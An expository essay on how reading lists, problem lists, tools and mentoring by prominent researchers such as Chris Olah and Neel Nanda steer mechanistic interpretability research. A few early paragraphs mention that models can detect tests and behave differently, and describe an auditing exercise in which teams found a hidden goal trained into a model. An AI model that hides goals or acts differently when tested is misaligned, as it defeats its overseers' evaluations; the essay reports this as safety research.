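# How informal curation by prominent researchers steers interpretability research

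## How interpretability researchers choose what to work on

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, often by studying the numbers inside it. The field is young, and much of its direction comes from outside formal scientific channels. A few well-known researchers and company laboratories publish reading lists, blog posts and lists of open problems, supervise newcomers, and post on social media about papers they like. Many people in the field use this guidance to decide what to work on. Only some of the available evidence can show how far such recommendations change the field's research agenda, meaning the questions and methods that researchers treat as worth working on.

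### What the research does

Engineers train a neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They feed data to a flexible system of simple arithmetic and adjust its internal numbers slightly after each example until it performs well. Anyone who has the network's files can see these numbers, called parameters, as well as the activations, which are the intermediate results the network computes for a given input, but it is much less clear what the numbers mean.

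Mechanistic interpretability, in the strict sense, means explaining a network by its internal causal mechanisms, but many people use the term loosely for one research community and its work. In their survey of this research, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define its two basic units. A feature is an interpretable property that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a group of features, linked by the network's weights, that carries out a task. For instance, a curve detector in an image model feeds later neurons that respond to more complex shapes.

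Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a small, complete example of interpretability research in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He took a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and worked out from its parameters how it reached its answers. The network used a trigonometric method that nobody had designed and that emerged in training. In outline, it turns each number into an angle on a circle and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and the corresponding one for sines, to find the position of the sum. Because a full turn leads back to the starting point, sums wrap around without a separate step.

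People who worry about the risks of advanced AI value such work because a system's behaviour under test is weak evidence of what it will do later. Nanda noted that models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Examining a model's internals might show whether it has detected a test. He also advocated linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Probes need so little compute that a company can run them every time somebody uses the model.

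One of his favourite results came from Anthropic, another AI company, where researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and the quickest had a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into recognisable parts. A contest between a few teams is weak evidence for the tool, but finding a hidden goal is very close to what safety researchers would like to do with real systems.

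### A young field

The interview's host, Rob Wiblin, estimated that "probably a handful" of people worked on mechanistic interpretability around 2020 and potentially hundreds by 2025. This is only an informed guess, but attendance at the field's workshops is consistent with it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third such workshop, that the second drew over 600 people at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Some of them presumably came from neighbouring fields.

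The wider field includes an older academic community, called NLP (natural language processing) interpretability here. It has studied the internals of language models since about 2016, publishing mainly at computational linguistics venues. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, reached its ninth edition in October 2026.

Publication databases make the mechanistic group look much smaller than it is. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning" alone. Part of the gap exists because many researchers do related work under other labels. But Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also point out that much mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases do not list. From the start, members of the group were used to finding important work outside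 journals.

Interpretability research has few barriers to entry. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a beginner can learn the basics from free coding tutorials and run experiments in a free online notebook, and that the field is "very shallow", with few concepts to learn before one can follow current papers. He recommended finding an interesting paper, replicating it and then extending it. At 26, he had already supervised about 50 junior researchers, many through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for a couple of months. The people he had met on this route included undergraduates, professors, software engineers and finance researchers. The route requires neither a doctorate nor an academic supervisor, though he gave no figure for how many people lacked either. He said that new people with weekly supervision often produce papers for top conferences within three or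 four months.

How much time people have affects how they choose interpretability topics. A doctoral student usually has a supervisor to discuss ideas with and several years in which to change direction. Someone with a free coding notebook and a few months has to choose a topic quickly, and a public list by a respected researcher is an obvious place to look.

### More papers than anyone can read

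Experienced researchers need a guide too. Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server where volunteer moderators check submissions for basic standards but do not peer-review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's own account of its troubles, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, or more than 1,300 a day across all subjects. Monthly submissions thus roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. In those last two years, submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold (Avasthi, 2026).

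AI tools that speed up research and writing drive much of this. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's staff were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more authors cutting one study into several papers, and more dense text written by AI. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Avasthi, a critic of the policy, objects that rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. It does not limit how many people submit, and in October, its first month, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

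Peer review still leaves more papers than one person can read. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, received 23,918 submissions in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a notice about one accepted paper. The conference marks roughly the top 2.2 per cent as "spotlights", which is still about 500 papers. Review articles might help, but arXiv stopped accepting unrefereed ones in computer science in late 2025, also because of low-effort AI text. Readers probably rely more on blogs and personal lists to survey the literature as a result.

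Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, in *Position*, a study of social media accounts that share machine-learning papers, argue that researchers increasingly rely on such accounts to find good work because the number of papers is growing. They worry that this reliance is making the academic process more centralised. When Wiblin asked Nanda how to keep up with interpretability, Nanda said he had no very good answer. He often hears about papers because people share them on Twitter, and he guesses that about one in three of those deserves the attention. He also tries to post about any interpretability paper he thinks is good.

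### What counts as informal curation

Informal curation means selecting and recommending papers, problems or methods outside peer review and formal funding decisions. Examples include a reading list, a blog post that sets out open problems, and a mentor's suggestion that a student drop one project for another. An endorsement is a public recommendation of a paper, person or method by someone with standing in the field.

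In peer review, editors or conference chairs appoint reviewers, who have to judge whatever authors submit, usually against written criteria, and the outcome is a decision about publication. A curator considers only work they have noticed, doesn't have to give reasons, and only offers advice, which readers can ignore. Funders and employers decide who gets money or a job, and rejected applicants generally find out. But when a curator never mentions a paper, its author cannot tell whether the curator disliked it or never saw it.

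The same person may do all of these things. Nanda leads a team at a company, supervises MATS scholars, posts about papers and helped to organise the 2025 workshop. The definition therefore applies to acts, not people. A supervisor who suggests what a scholar should study is curating informally, although choosing which applicant to supervise is close to hiring. Some acts, such as selecting workshop papers, fall in between. The call for papers in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) includes a request for reviewers, as any conference's would. But the workshop is non-archival and welcomes papers that the main conference has already accepted, so a place there mainly adds visibility rather than a publication.

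### Four channels of influence

The simplest way a recommendation can change a research agenda is by changing what people read. Someone with an hour to spare reads the paper at the top of a trusted list and skips a similar one because they don't have time for both. This can happen even if they don't defer to the curator's opinions.

Curation can also change what people believe is promising, including people who already knew the work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that too large a share of the field was trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. A listener who learned no new experimental result from that remark might still think less of the approach, because Nanda had seen more attempts than they had. This inference is often reasonable, but it depends on how good his judgement is, and he warned listeners not to assume that he was right.

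Tools and mentors can influence which problems researchers choose without changing their views about which problems matter. A tutorial or code library makes one kind of experiment easier, and beginners who have learned one set of techniques tend to pick problems that suit them. Supervisors are scarcer than tutorials, so their interests limit which projects newcomers can get help with. The effect may also pass from one cohort to the next. MATS lists among the results of its summer 2024 programme that one scholar co-founded Decode Research, an organisation that builds interpretability tools. Later entrants can then use those tools.

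The remaining channel is hiring and funding. If managers and investors take their view of the field from its best-known members, endorsement can decide which researchers have jobs in two years. The sums are no longer small. Goodfire, a start-up that wants to turn mechanistic interpretability into products, raised $50 million in 2025, before it had a product. Nanda said he was baffled by this. This channel is probably slower than the others and harder to reverse, because a team hired to pursue one method does not disband when opinion changes.

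### Attention, citations and choice of topic

People often conflate three outcomes when they make claims about influential researchers. The first is attention, which includes views, downloads, reposts and attendance at talks. The second is citation in later papers. The third, and the only one that changes the research agenda, is choice of topic, when someone decides to spend months on a question instead of the one they would otherwise have worked on.

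A post can be popular without changing what its readers work on. An author can also cite it in a sentence, as background, as a courtesy or to disagree, without altering any experiments. Influence can also go uncited, particularly in interpretability, where a newcomer may take a whole project from a list of problems on a blog. A database that does not index blogs will not record that influence. Citation counts can therefore overstate a curator's effect on the agenda or miss it altogether.

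A field's growth can also distort measurements of which topics researchers choose. If 10 of a field's 50 projects use a method one year and 30 of 150 use it the next, the count has tripled, but the share is still one fifth and researchers are no keener on the method than before. In a field that grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, the number of papers on almost any topic will rise after almost any endorsement.

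### What else could explain a shift

Even a real rise in a topic's share does not prove that an endorsement caused it, because nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done without the endorsement. At least four other explanations could account for the rise.

Papers that prominent researchers endorse may simply be better than the rest. A curator with good judgement picks papers that would have succeeded anyway, so better curators will look more influential. Researchers try to correct for this with a matched comparison, pairing each endorsed paper with a similar one that received no endorsement. They can only match papers on qualities that have been measured, and originality is hard to measure.

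Cheap tools may have become available at the same time as the endorsement, or funding may have shifted. These cases are hard to judge because endorsement can also work through tools and funding, so it matters whether they would have come anyway. A tool is part of a curator's influence if the curator's praise led people to build or adopt it, but if a company was about to release it regardless, the curator may deserve no credit for the research that followed.

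Finally, prominent researchers and the rest of the field may have reacted to the same news. Early mechanistic work studied image models, and the field then turned to language models. Although it would be easy to find prominent people who recommended the turn, language models had become the most important systems in AI, so researchers who never read a recommendation had the same reason to study them. Dates help a little, since an endorsement cannot have caused a shift that began before it, but they do not help when the endorsement and the shift both follow the news by a few weeks.

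Three terms describe patterns that influence may produce when these tests don't rule it out. The Matthew effect is the tendency of already recognised scientists to receive more credit than others for work of the same quality. For example, two teams might publish equally good versions of a finding, but readers remember only the version from the team with a famous member.

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices because they give those choices more weight than their own private information. Their choices then add no new information, so a hundred researchers may be relying on the judgement of the first two or three.

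Premature convergence happens when a community settles on one approach before testing the alternatives fairly. That approach may turn out to be the best, but the community does not yet have the evidence to know.

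## Anthropic's circuits papers and the word "mechanistic"

Much of interpretability's current vocabulary, including the word "mechanistic", comes from one line of research that Chris Olah led at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. To many newcomers, the field seems to begin with this work. The founding papers of this research appeared outside ordinary peer review.

### From image models to language models

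In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neural networks as early biologists studied tissue under the microscope, one small part at a time. They worked on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine. One of these neurons detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

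"Zoom In" claimed that networks consist of features people can understand, that the connections between features form circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It labelled all three claims speculative and offered only anecdotal evidence for the third. But it also presented them as normative claims about how it is useful to understand networks, which amounts to advice on what to work on. It answered the objection that such research was too qualitative to be science by pointing out that the first drawings of cells were qualitative too. It also argued that circuits are testable, because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. A later paper, "Curve Circuits", set the weights of curve detectors by hand according to its account of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved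 much like the trained ones.

The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles that ran until April 2021 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. Distill described the contents as "early stage exploratory research". Anyone could suggest an article in an open chat channel, but the thread's existing authors decided whether to include it, and an outside editor stepped in only if they disagreed. So the people who proposed the programme also chose which work joined it.

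After Olah and some of his colleagues moved to Anthropic, they started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on its own website. Its articles sometimes carry comments from researchers the authors invited. This is a weaker check than peer review, where authors don't choose their critics. Two outsiders published replications beneath a 2022 paper. The team later reported that a software bug had distorted a diagram in the series' first paper, and printed the old and corrected versions. It also posts rougher notes, which it asked readers of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

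### The appeal of induction heads

The thread's first paper dealt with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the standard equations so that the output of a head at position i is

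hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, Aᵢⱼ is how strongly position i attends to position j, and W is a matrix of values set during training. The formula separates which positions a head reads from (A) from what it copies (W), so researchers can study the two independently. To keep the problem manageable, the team used attention-only models with at most two layers. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and components other than attention.

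In the two-layer models, Anthropic's researchers found what they called induction heads. *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's terminology by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), illustrates them with the sequence "ABABA", after which a model should predict "B". This takes two heads. The first, in the earlier layer, records at each position which token came just before it, so both Bs are marked "after A". At the final A, the second head attends to the positions with that mark and copies their token, "B", into the prediction. One layer is not enough, because the marks must exist before the second head can use them. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, so a model that has just read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" will favour "sat", even if it saw no such sentence in training.

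This explanation understandably attracted people, since it fits in a paragraph, refers to identifiable parts of the network and makes predictions that an outsider can check. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, checked them in one of the invited replications. He replaced the first head's attention with an exact rule, "look one token back", and recovered 99 per cent of the performance that the model loses without that head. A simple rule for the second head recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for longer matches raised this to about 75 per cent, which left about a quarter of what the head does unexplained.

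*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then presented evidence that induction heads account for most of language models' ability to learn from what they have already read, which lets them predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The researchers studied 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. The models acquired most of this ability abruptly, early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. They posted the paper to arXiv in September 2022, six months after it appeared on the thread.

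### Four meanings of one word

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image model's decision. Saliency methods dominated interpretability in computer vision at the time, but many researchers had begun to doubt them. Elhage and colleagues first defined the term explicitly, comparing the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

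By 2024, people were using the term in four senses. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary 2019 paper in which computational linguists used probes to show that a model's activations contain grammatical information, but did not test whether the model uses it.

| Sense | What it covers | The 2019 probing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
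| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Anything from the mechanistic community | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes |

The narrow cultural sense is strange because it describes a paper's authors rather than its methods. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher whom Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, wrote that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe found a similar difficulty in Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field, which gave no strict technical definition and described mechanistic work as work that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

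Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this as a historical accident. Circuits were a new idea in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language in 2021, language researchers had been analysing neurons, attention heads and internal representations for about five years. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018, and by 2020 the main computational linguistics conference had its own interpretability track. Machine-learning researchers could easily miss this work. Saphra had earlier found that, at ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference.

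The two groups also read different things. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many computational linguists did not know the new community existed, and its members may have mistaken the linguists' silence on the forums for lack of interest.

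### Rediscovered methods

Activation patching is the clearest example of a method whose origins were forgotten. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, such as sentences about Paris and Rome, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, those activations carry information that the model uses. In his guide, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper known as ROME, but groups led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the ROME paper, which used it.

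More often, an argument recurred. Around 2018, computational linguists discovered that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and interventions that test whether a model uses the information. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's view, the linear probes and sparse autoencoders of later mechanistic work have many of the same problems, and recent demands to test autoencoders by intervention repeat the earlier debate. Computational linguists had also been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018.

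When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, the older group complained in public. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a paper on controlling models through their representations important work, but wrote that it failed to engage with "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. That paper was not one of the circuits papers. Others said particular results were not new, or joked about the season for reinventing probes.

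Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had cited some of the older literature. They wrote that they followed the lead of several earlier studies of attention heads, and they referred readers to a review of research on BERT, the language model that computational linguists studied most. They also said that their mathematical observations were mostly not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads went further than the older studies, which had described predictable heads individually but not how pairs of heads interact.

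Some of the forgetting therefore probably happened after the papers, in the material that introduced people to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides often start their accounts of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Nanda, a co-author of both circuits papers, wrote or contributed to some of these guides. By early 2023, according to the podcast AXRP (2023), he was producing resources to help build the field. A newcomer who started with such a guide could learn the techniques well without hearing of BlackboxNLP.

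### Why the older community took the name

Despite the complaints, many computational linguists began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons. Professors need students, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech had noticed that incoming PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at some elite universities held discussions of the subject with free pizza. Charities in the effective altruism movement, many of which worry about catastrophic risks from AI, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers could also use the term to show their interest in what had become a very lively discussion.

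Researchers can adopt a label without changing what they study. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, classes 140 papers as mechanistic. Even in this group, the two most common approaches were probing and tests of behaviour, both used for years by the older community. Many of these papers combine several methods, so the label isn't necessarily wrong. But a rising count of "mechanistic" papers would partly reflect new names for existing work, and so would overstate how much the circuits papers had changed what people study.

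Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence of an effect on research topics. Promising results from Anthropic in 2023 led to a burst of follow-up papers within a year.

### Whether the split slowed research

Saphra and Wiegreffe make a convincing case that one group's writings shaped the field's language and how its members see its history. They also document specific papers that missed relevant work. They do not measure how much this slowed progress, and the effect could be small.

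Much of the evidence is social media posts by people whose work had gone uncited. The posts show that the problem existed, but not how common it was or whether mechanistic papers missed more prior work than other papers in a fast-growing field. Both authors had published in the older tradition, but they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda before publication. They sorted papers by each author's background and professional network, which is reasonable but leaves room for judgement.

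Suppose a newcomer spends three months on a result already published in 2019. The field loses those months if the newcomer would otherwise have read the earlier paper and built on it. But if they would otherwise have worked outside interpretability, the field loses nothing and gains an independent replication and a trained researcher. This second case may be common, since Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity and much of its recent growth. The stronger argument for a loss is that a group that doesn't know why early probing studies failed may publish mistakes that others then rely on, a problem that more recruits will not fix.

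It is also uncertain how much credit Anthropic's papers deserve for the field's popularity, since some people who joined the mechanistic community would presumably have turned to language models anyway. Without the papers, they might have gone to BlackboxNLP or never heard that one could look inside a model.

### An executive's endorsement

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this line of research its most prominent recommendation in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that AI might become extremely powerful before anyone could understand it, and compared the goal to an MRI scanner for AI models. He said it was an ideal time to join the field, urged rival companies to invest more, and advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. He also set Anthropic a target of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

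Amodei's short history of the field follows Olah's career. It begins with work on vision models from 2014 to 2020, after which he, Olah and others founded Anthropic and turned to "the emerging area of language". The main text does not mention the computational linguists already working in that area. Amodei warned that his account was coloured by what he had seen personally, and he added in a footnote that people had tried to explain neural networks for nearly as long as the networks had existed. He wrote that Olah stood out for trying to understand everything inside them. This is a fair description of Olah's ambition, but a reader who knew only the essay would date research on the internals of language models to 2021, as readers of the popular guides might.

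In another footnote, Amodei complained of "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He had heard, but did not claim to know, that ICML had rejected a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on grounds that seemed to be a pretext. Conferences reject workshops for many reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history gives a more ordinary explanation for academic coolness in general: some academics had watched newcomers get attention for ideas the academics recognised. The workshop returned to ICML in 2026.

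No study seems to have measured whether the essay changed anyone's plans, and Amodei's position would make its effect hard to isolate. As chief executive, he can fund the research he praises, and he wrote that Anthropic was doubling down on interpretability, investing in start-ups and hoping for a commercial advantage. If the number of jobs rose afterwards, Anthropic's spending alone could explain the increase. The essay could still have influenced people Anthropic does not pay, such as the academics and neuroscientists he invited to switch fields.

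### How far the two groups have merged

People from the two communities now write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent safety groups, as well as academics such as David Bau and Mor Geva. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, has Saphra as an author, along with Hassan Sajjad, who was publishing probing studies of translation models in 2017. Its history begins with networks of the 1980s and 1990s, decades before the circuits papers, and covers the probing research of the 2010s. Barez, Wu and colleagues write that scattered communities "increasingly converged" under the mechanistic label. They don't support this with figures, but the author list is some evidence for it.

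The groups have also begun to share a way of measuring progress. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares methods from both traditions on the same tasks. Wiegreffe is the co-author of the 2024 history, and Geiger led one of the two groups that used activation patching in 2020. In one task a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A method proposes a circuit that supposedly does this, and the benchmark keeps the circuit while replacing activations elsewhere with those from a different sentence, which is activation patching again. The score is

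f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures the preference for the right name over the wrong one, C is the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit on its own prefers "Mary" as strongly as the whole network does.

BlackboxNLP adopted this benchmark for a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team did well by combining several existing ways of finding circuits, including some derived from a technique Nanda published in 2023. Only four teams entered, with ten methods between them, so participation fell short of the community-wide effort that was intended.

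The workshops remain separate, although BlackboxNLP's 2025 *Call for Papers* lists mechanistic interpretability among its topics. That year the workshop received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers. In 2026 it added a reproducibility challenge, which invited researchers to re-examine the baselines of published interpretability work. A restrictive policy on preprints was one reason for mechanistic researchers to avoid computational linguistics venues. That policy had ended by 2024, so habit and audience probably explain more of the separation now.

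Researchers disagree about how far the name has spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe titled a section of their history "We are all mechanistic now". A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka agreed that the clash had led to a productive exchange but said academia had not broadly adopted the term. They were looking at all of explainable AI, where many researchers have no connection with either group, so both statements may be true.

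Citations would be a better test than labels or author lists, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often each community cites the other. Such a count would have to compare papers of similar age, because machine-learning researchers cite recent work far more than old work. A mechanistic paper from 2026 might omit a 2018 probing study only because of the study's age.

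## Neel Nanda's reading lists, problem lists and mentoring

Neel Nanda is probably the most active individual curator in interpretability, and he wrote some of the guides whose history of language-model research begins in 2021 or 2022. He told 80,000 Hours that Chris Olah hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. He later moved to Google DeepMind. Since 2022 he has published two annotated reading lists, a list of 200 research problems, a software library and a career guide, and he has supervised about 60 junior researchers. Most of this material is public, so anyone can check what he recommended and when he changed his mind, but it is much harder to find out how many people took his advice.

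### Two annotated lists

Nanda published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* in October 2022 for people who wanted to enter the field. He wrote that he had learned a lot from other researchers' unfiltered opinions and wanted to share his own, and warned that some of his were controversial. He sorted the papers into four tiers of priority.

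In July 2024 he replaced it with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, meant for someone who wants to catch up quickly. He said it was not a literature review, that he strongly favoured recent work, and that he had not tried to credit the first paper on each idea. This time he grouped the papers by topic, such as superposition, sparse autoencoders and activation patching, and bolded the most important titles.

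Nanda also advised readers on how to read the papers, and many entries have notes headed "Deeply engage with" and "Skim or skip". For Elhage and colleagues' paper on transformer circuits, he told readers to work through how attention heads operate and why induction heads need two layers, but to skip the eigenvalues, which he thought gave the least insight for the effort. For the later paper on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues, he recommended the key concepts and two of the arguments, and advised skipping "all the rigour". This is sensible for someone who only needs the idea, but the rigour includes much of the evidence on whether induction heads matter in large models. Readers who skip it may end up more confident than Olsson and colleagues, who rated that evidence as only medium.

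Nanda also suggested that reading his summaries might be about as good as skimming the papers, so some readers probably know several of them only through his account.

One section of the 2024 list covers exciting papers that later work corrected, because Nanda thinks such cases train people to doubt their own results. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board internally. Linear probes could not read the board from the network's activations, though more complex probes could. Nanda then found that linear probes worked if they tested whether a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the network recorded that instead of whether the square was black or white.

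### What entered and what left

The list grew from 21 entries to 41, with ten entries appearing in both versions. These counts include each annotated paper, post or series as one entry and exclude software, interviews and an item called "Everything else Chris Olah has ever written".

| | 2022 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 21 | 41 |
| From Anthropic | 5 (24%) | 6 (15%) |
| From Nanda, his team or his mentees | 4 (19%) | at least 18 (44%) |
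| From NLP interpretability, counted generously | 3 (14%) | 4 (10%) |
| In the section on sparse autoencoders | no such section | 8 (20%) |

The rows overlap, since Nanda co-wrote three of the Anthropic papers on each list.

The first list, from 2022, relied on Olah more than Anthropic's share of it suggests. Olah or teams he worked with at OpenAI and Anthropic produced 12 of the 21 entries, including all six in the top two tiers. Nanda called him "far and away the best interpretability researcher in the world", and admitted to some bias. By 2024 Nanda had dropped Olah's essay "Zoom In", which had opened the first list, and nearly all the research on image models.

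The share from Nanda's own circle more than doubled. He said that he "shamelessly" recommended his own work and had probably not always marked it. Half of the 18 entries came from his scholars at MATS, the mentoring programme, and none of those papers existed in October 2022, so some increase was likely. Whether 44 per cent is too much depends on how much of the field's best work his group produced, and there is no neutral measure of that. He also demoted the induction heads paper, which he co-wrote, and his study of modular addition to the bonus section, remarking that nothing important had properly built on either.

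Entries from NLP interpretability, the older academic tradition, are hard to count because researchers move between groups. The three in 2022 were a survey of research on the language model BERT and two Google studies of BERT. In 2024 Nanda kept one of the Google studies, added a method by Atticus Geiger's group, and included two papers whose lead authors came from academic language research. He dropped the survey of BERT and a broader survey. In 2022 he had written that he was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability, but he had suggested skimming the broader survey, partly to check whether he was being arrogant. The oldest entry on the 2024 list is a blog post from 2020.

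Nanda's decision not to credit first papers led to one omission from his 2024 list. After publishing the 2022 list, he added a note with 15 items he wanted to include later. One was "Causal Mediation Analysis", which is almost certainly the 2020 study in which Jesse Vig's group used activation patching on language models. Ten of the 15 made the 2024 list, but this one did not, although Nanda gives "causal mediation analysis" there as another name for activation patching. He recommended a coding tutorial and newer papers instead.

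The list has also reached the formal literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an academic review, cites the second version.

### Two hundred problems

In late 2022 Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for newcomers looking for a place to start. He sorted the problems into nine categories, including small language models, circuits in real language models, training dynamics, image models and reinforcement learning, and graded them by difficulty from A to D. He guessed that a beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, a B in several weeks and a C in an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed planning. He starred the problems he found exciting, and said he chose them entirely by personal taste.

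Nanda's problem list made his published results easy to extend. One problem is to work out how a small network adds five-digit numbers, and whether its method resembles the trigonometric one he had found for modular addition. A problem like this helps beginners because they can compare their results with a worked example. It also encourages more people to work on a topic he had made popular.

A reader, Jay Bailey, soon put the problems into a sortable table, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, where people could report what they were working on and look for collaborators. Nanda described his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as partly "an ad" for the series. The spreadsheet might show which problems people chose, but nobody seems to have published a count.

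In July 2024, after recommending the series for about a year and a half, Nanda added a notice that he no longer considered it a reliable source of problems because it did not mention sparse autoencoders. The notice warned later readers, but anyone who had just started a three-month project from the series had to decide whether to continue.

### A library and a course

Nanda also wrote TransformerLens, a free library for running experiments on language models. Researchers previously had to write their own code to intercept a model's activations. TransformerLens gives models from different developers a common internal layout and adds hooks, points at which a researcher can save, change or replace activations while the model runs. Activation patching then takes only a few lines of code. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to Garçon, Anthropic's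 private library, so Nanda gave outsiders a kind of tool that only Anthropic's staff had. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still calls TransformerLens a key practical tool.

TransformerLens's design made some projects easier than others. As *nnterp* (2025) explains, TransformerLens uses its own implementation of each model, while NNsight, a rival library, wraps the original code. In a September 2025 career guide, Nanda recommended TransformerLens for models of up to about nine billion parameters and NNsight for larger ones, though he added that a new version of TransformerLens handled large models well. For several years, then, a beginner who knew only TransformerLens had a practical reason to study small models.

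The TransformerLens documentation has a gallery of eight research projects that used the library. Nanda is an author of five of them, and six appear on one of his reading lists or in the note of planned additions. The gallery is small and dates from the library's early years, so it doesn't show who uses the library today.

ARENA, a training course in AI safety, teaches many of the same skills. Its founder, Callum McDougall, was one of Nanda's MATS scholars and a lead author of a paper included in the 2024 list. For both sparse autoencoders and activation patching, Nanda sent readers to ARENA's tutorials first, because he thought explanations with code were much better than papers for learning a technique. The course also covers topics outside Nanda's interests. In May and June 2026, it had an optional introductory week, followed by a week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability,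 a week on reinforcement learning, a week on testing language models, and a final week of projects.

ARENA had recently added material on linear probes and attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how recognisable features inside a model lead to its answer. Nanda had recommended both in his 2025 guide. McDougall's team may have followed his advice or just read the same new papers.

### Sixty mentees

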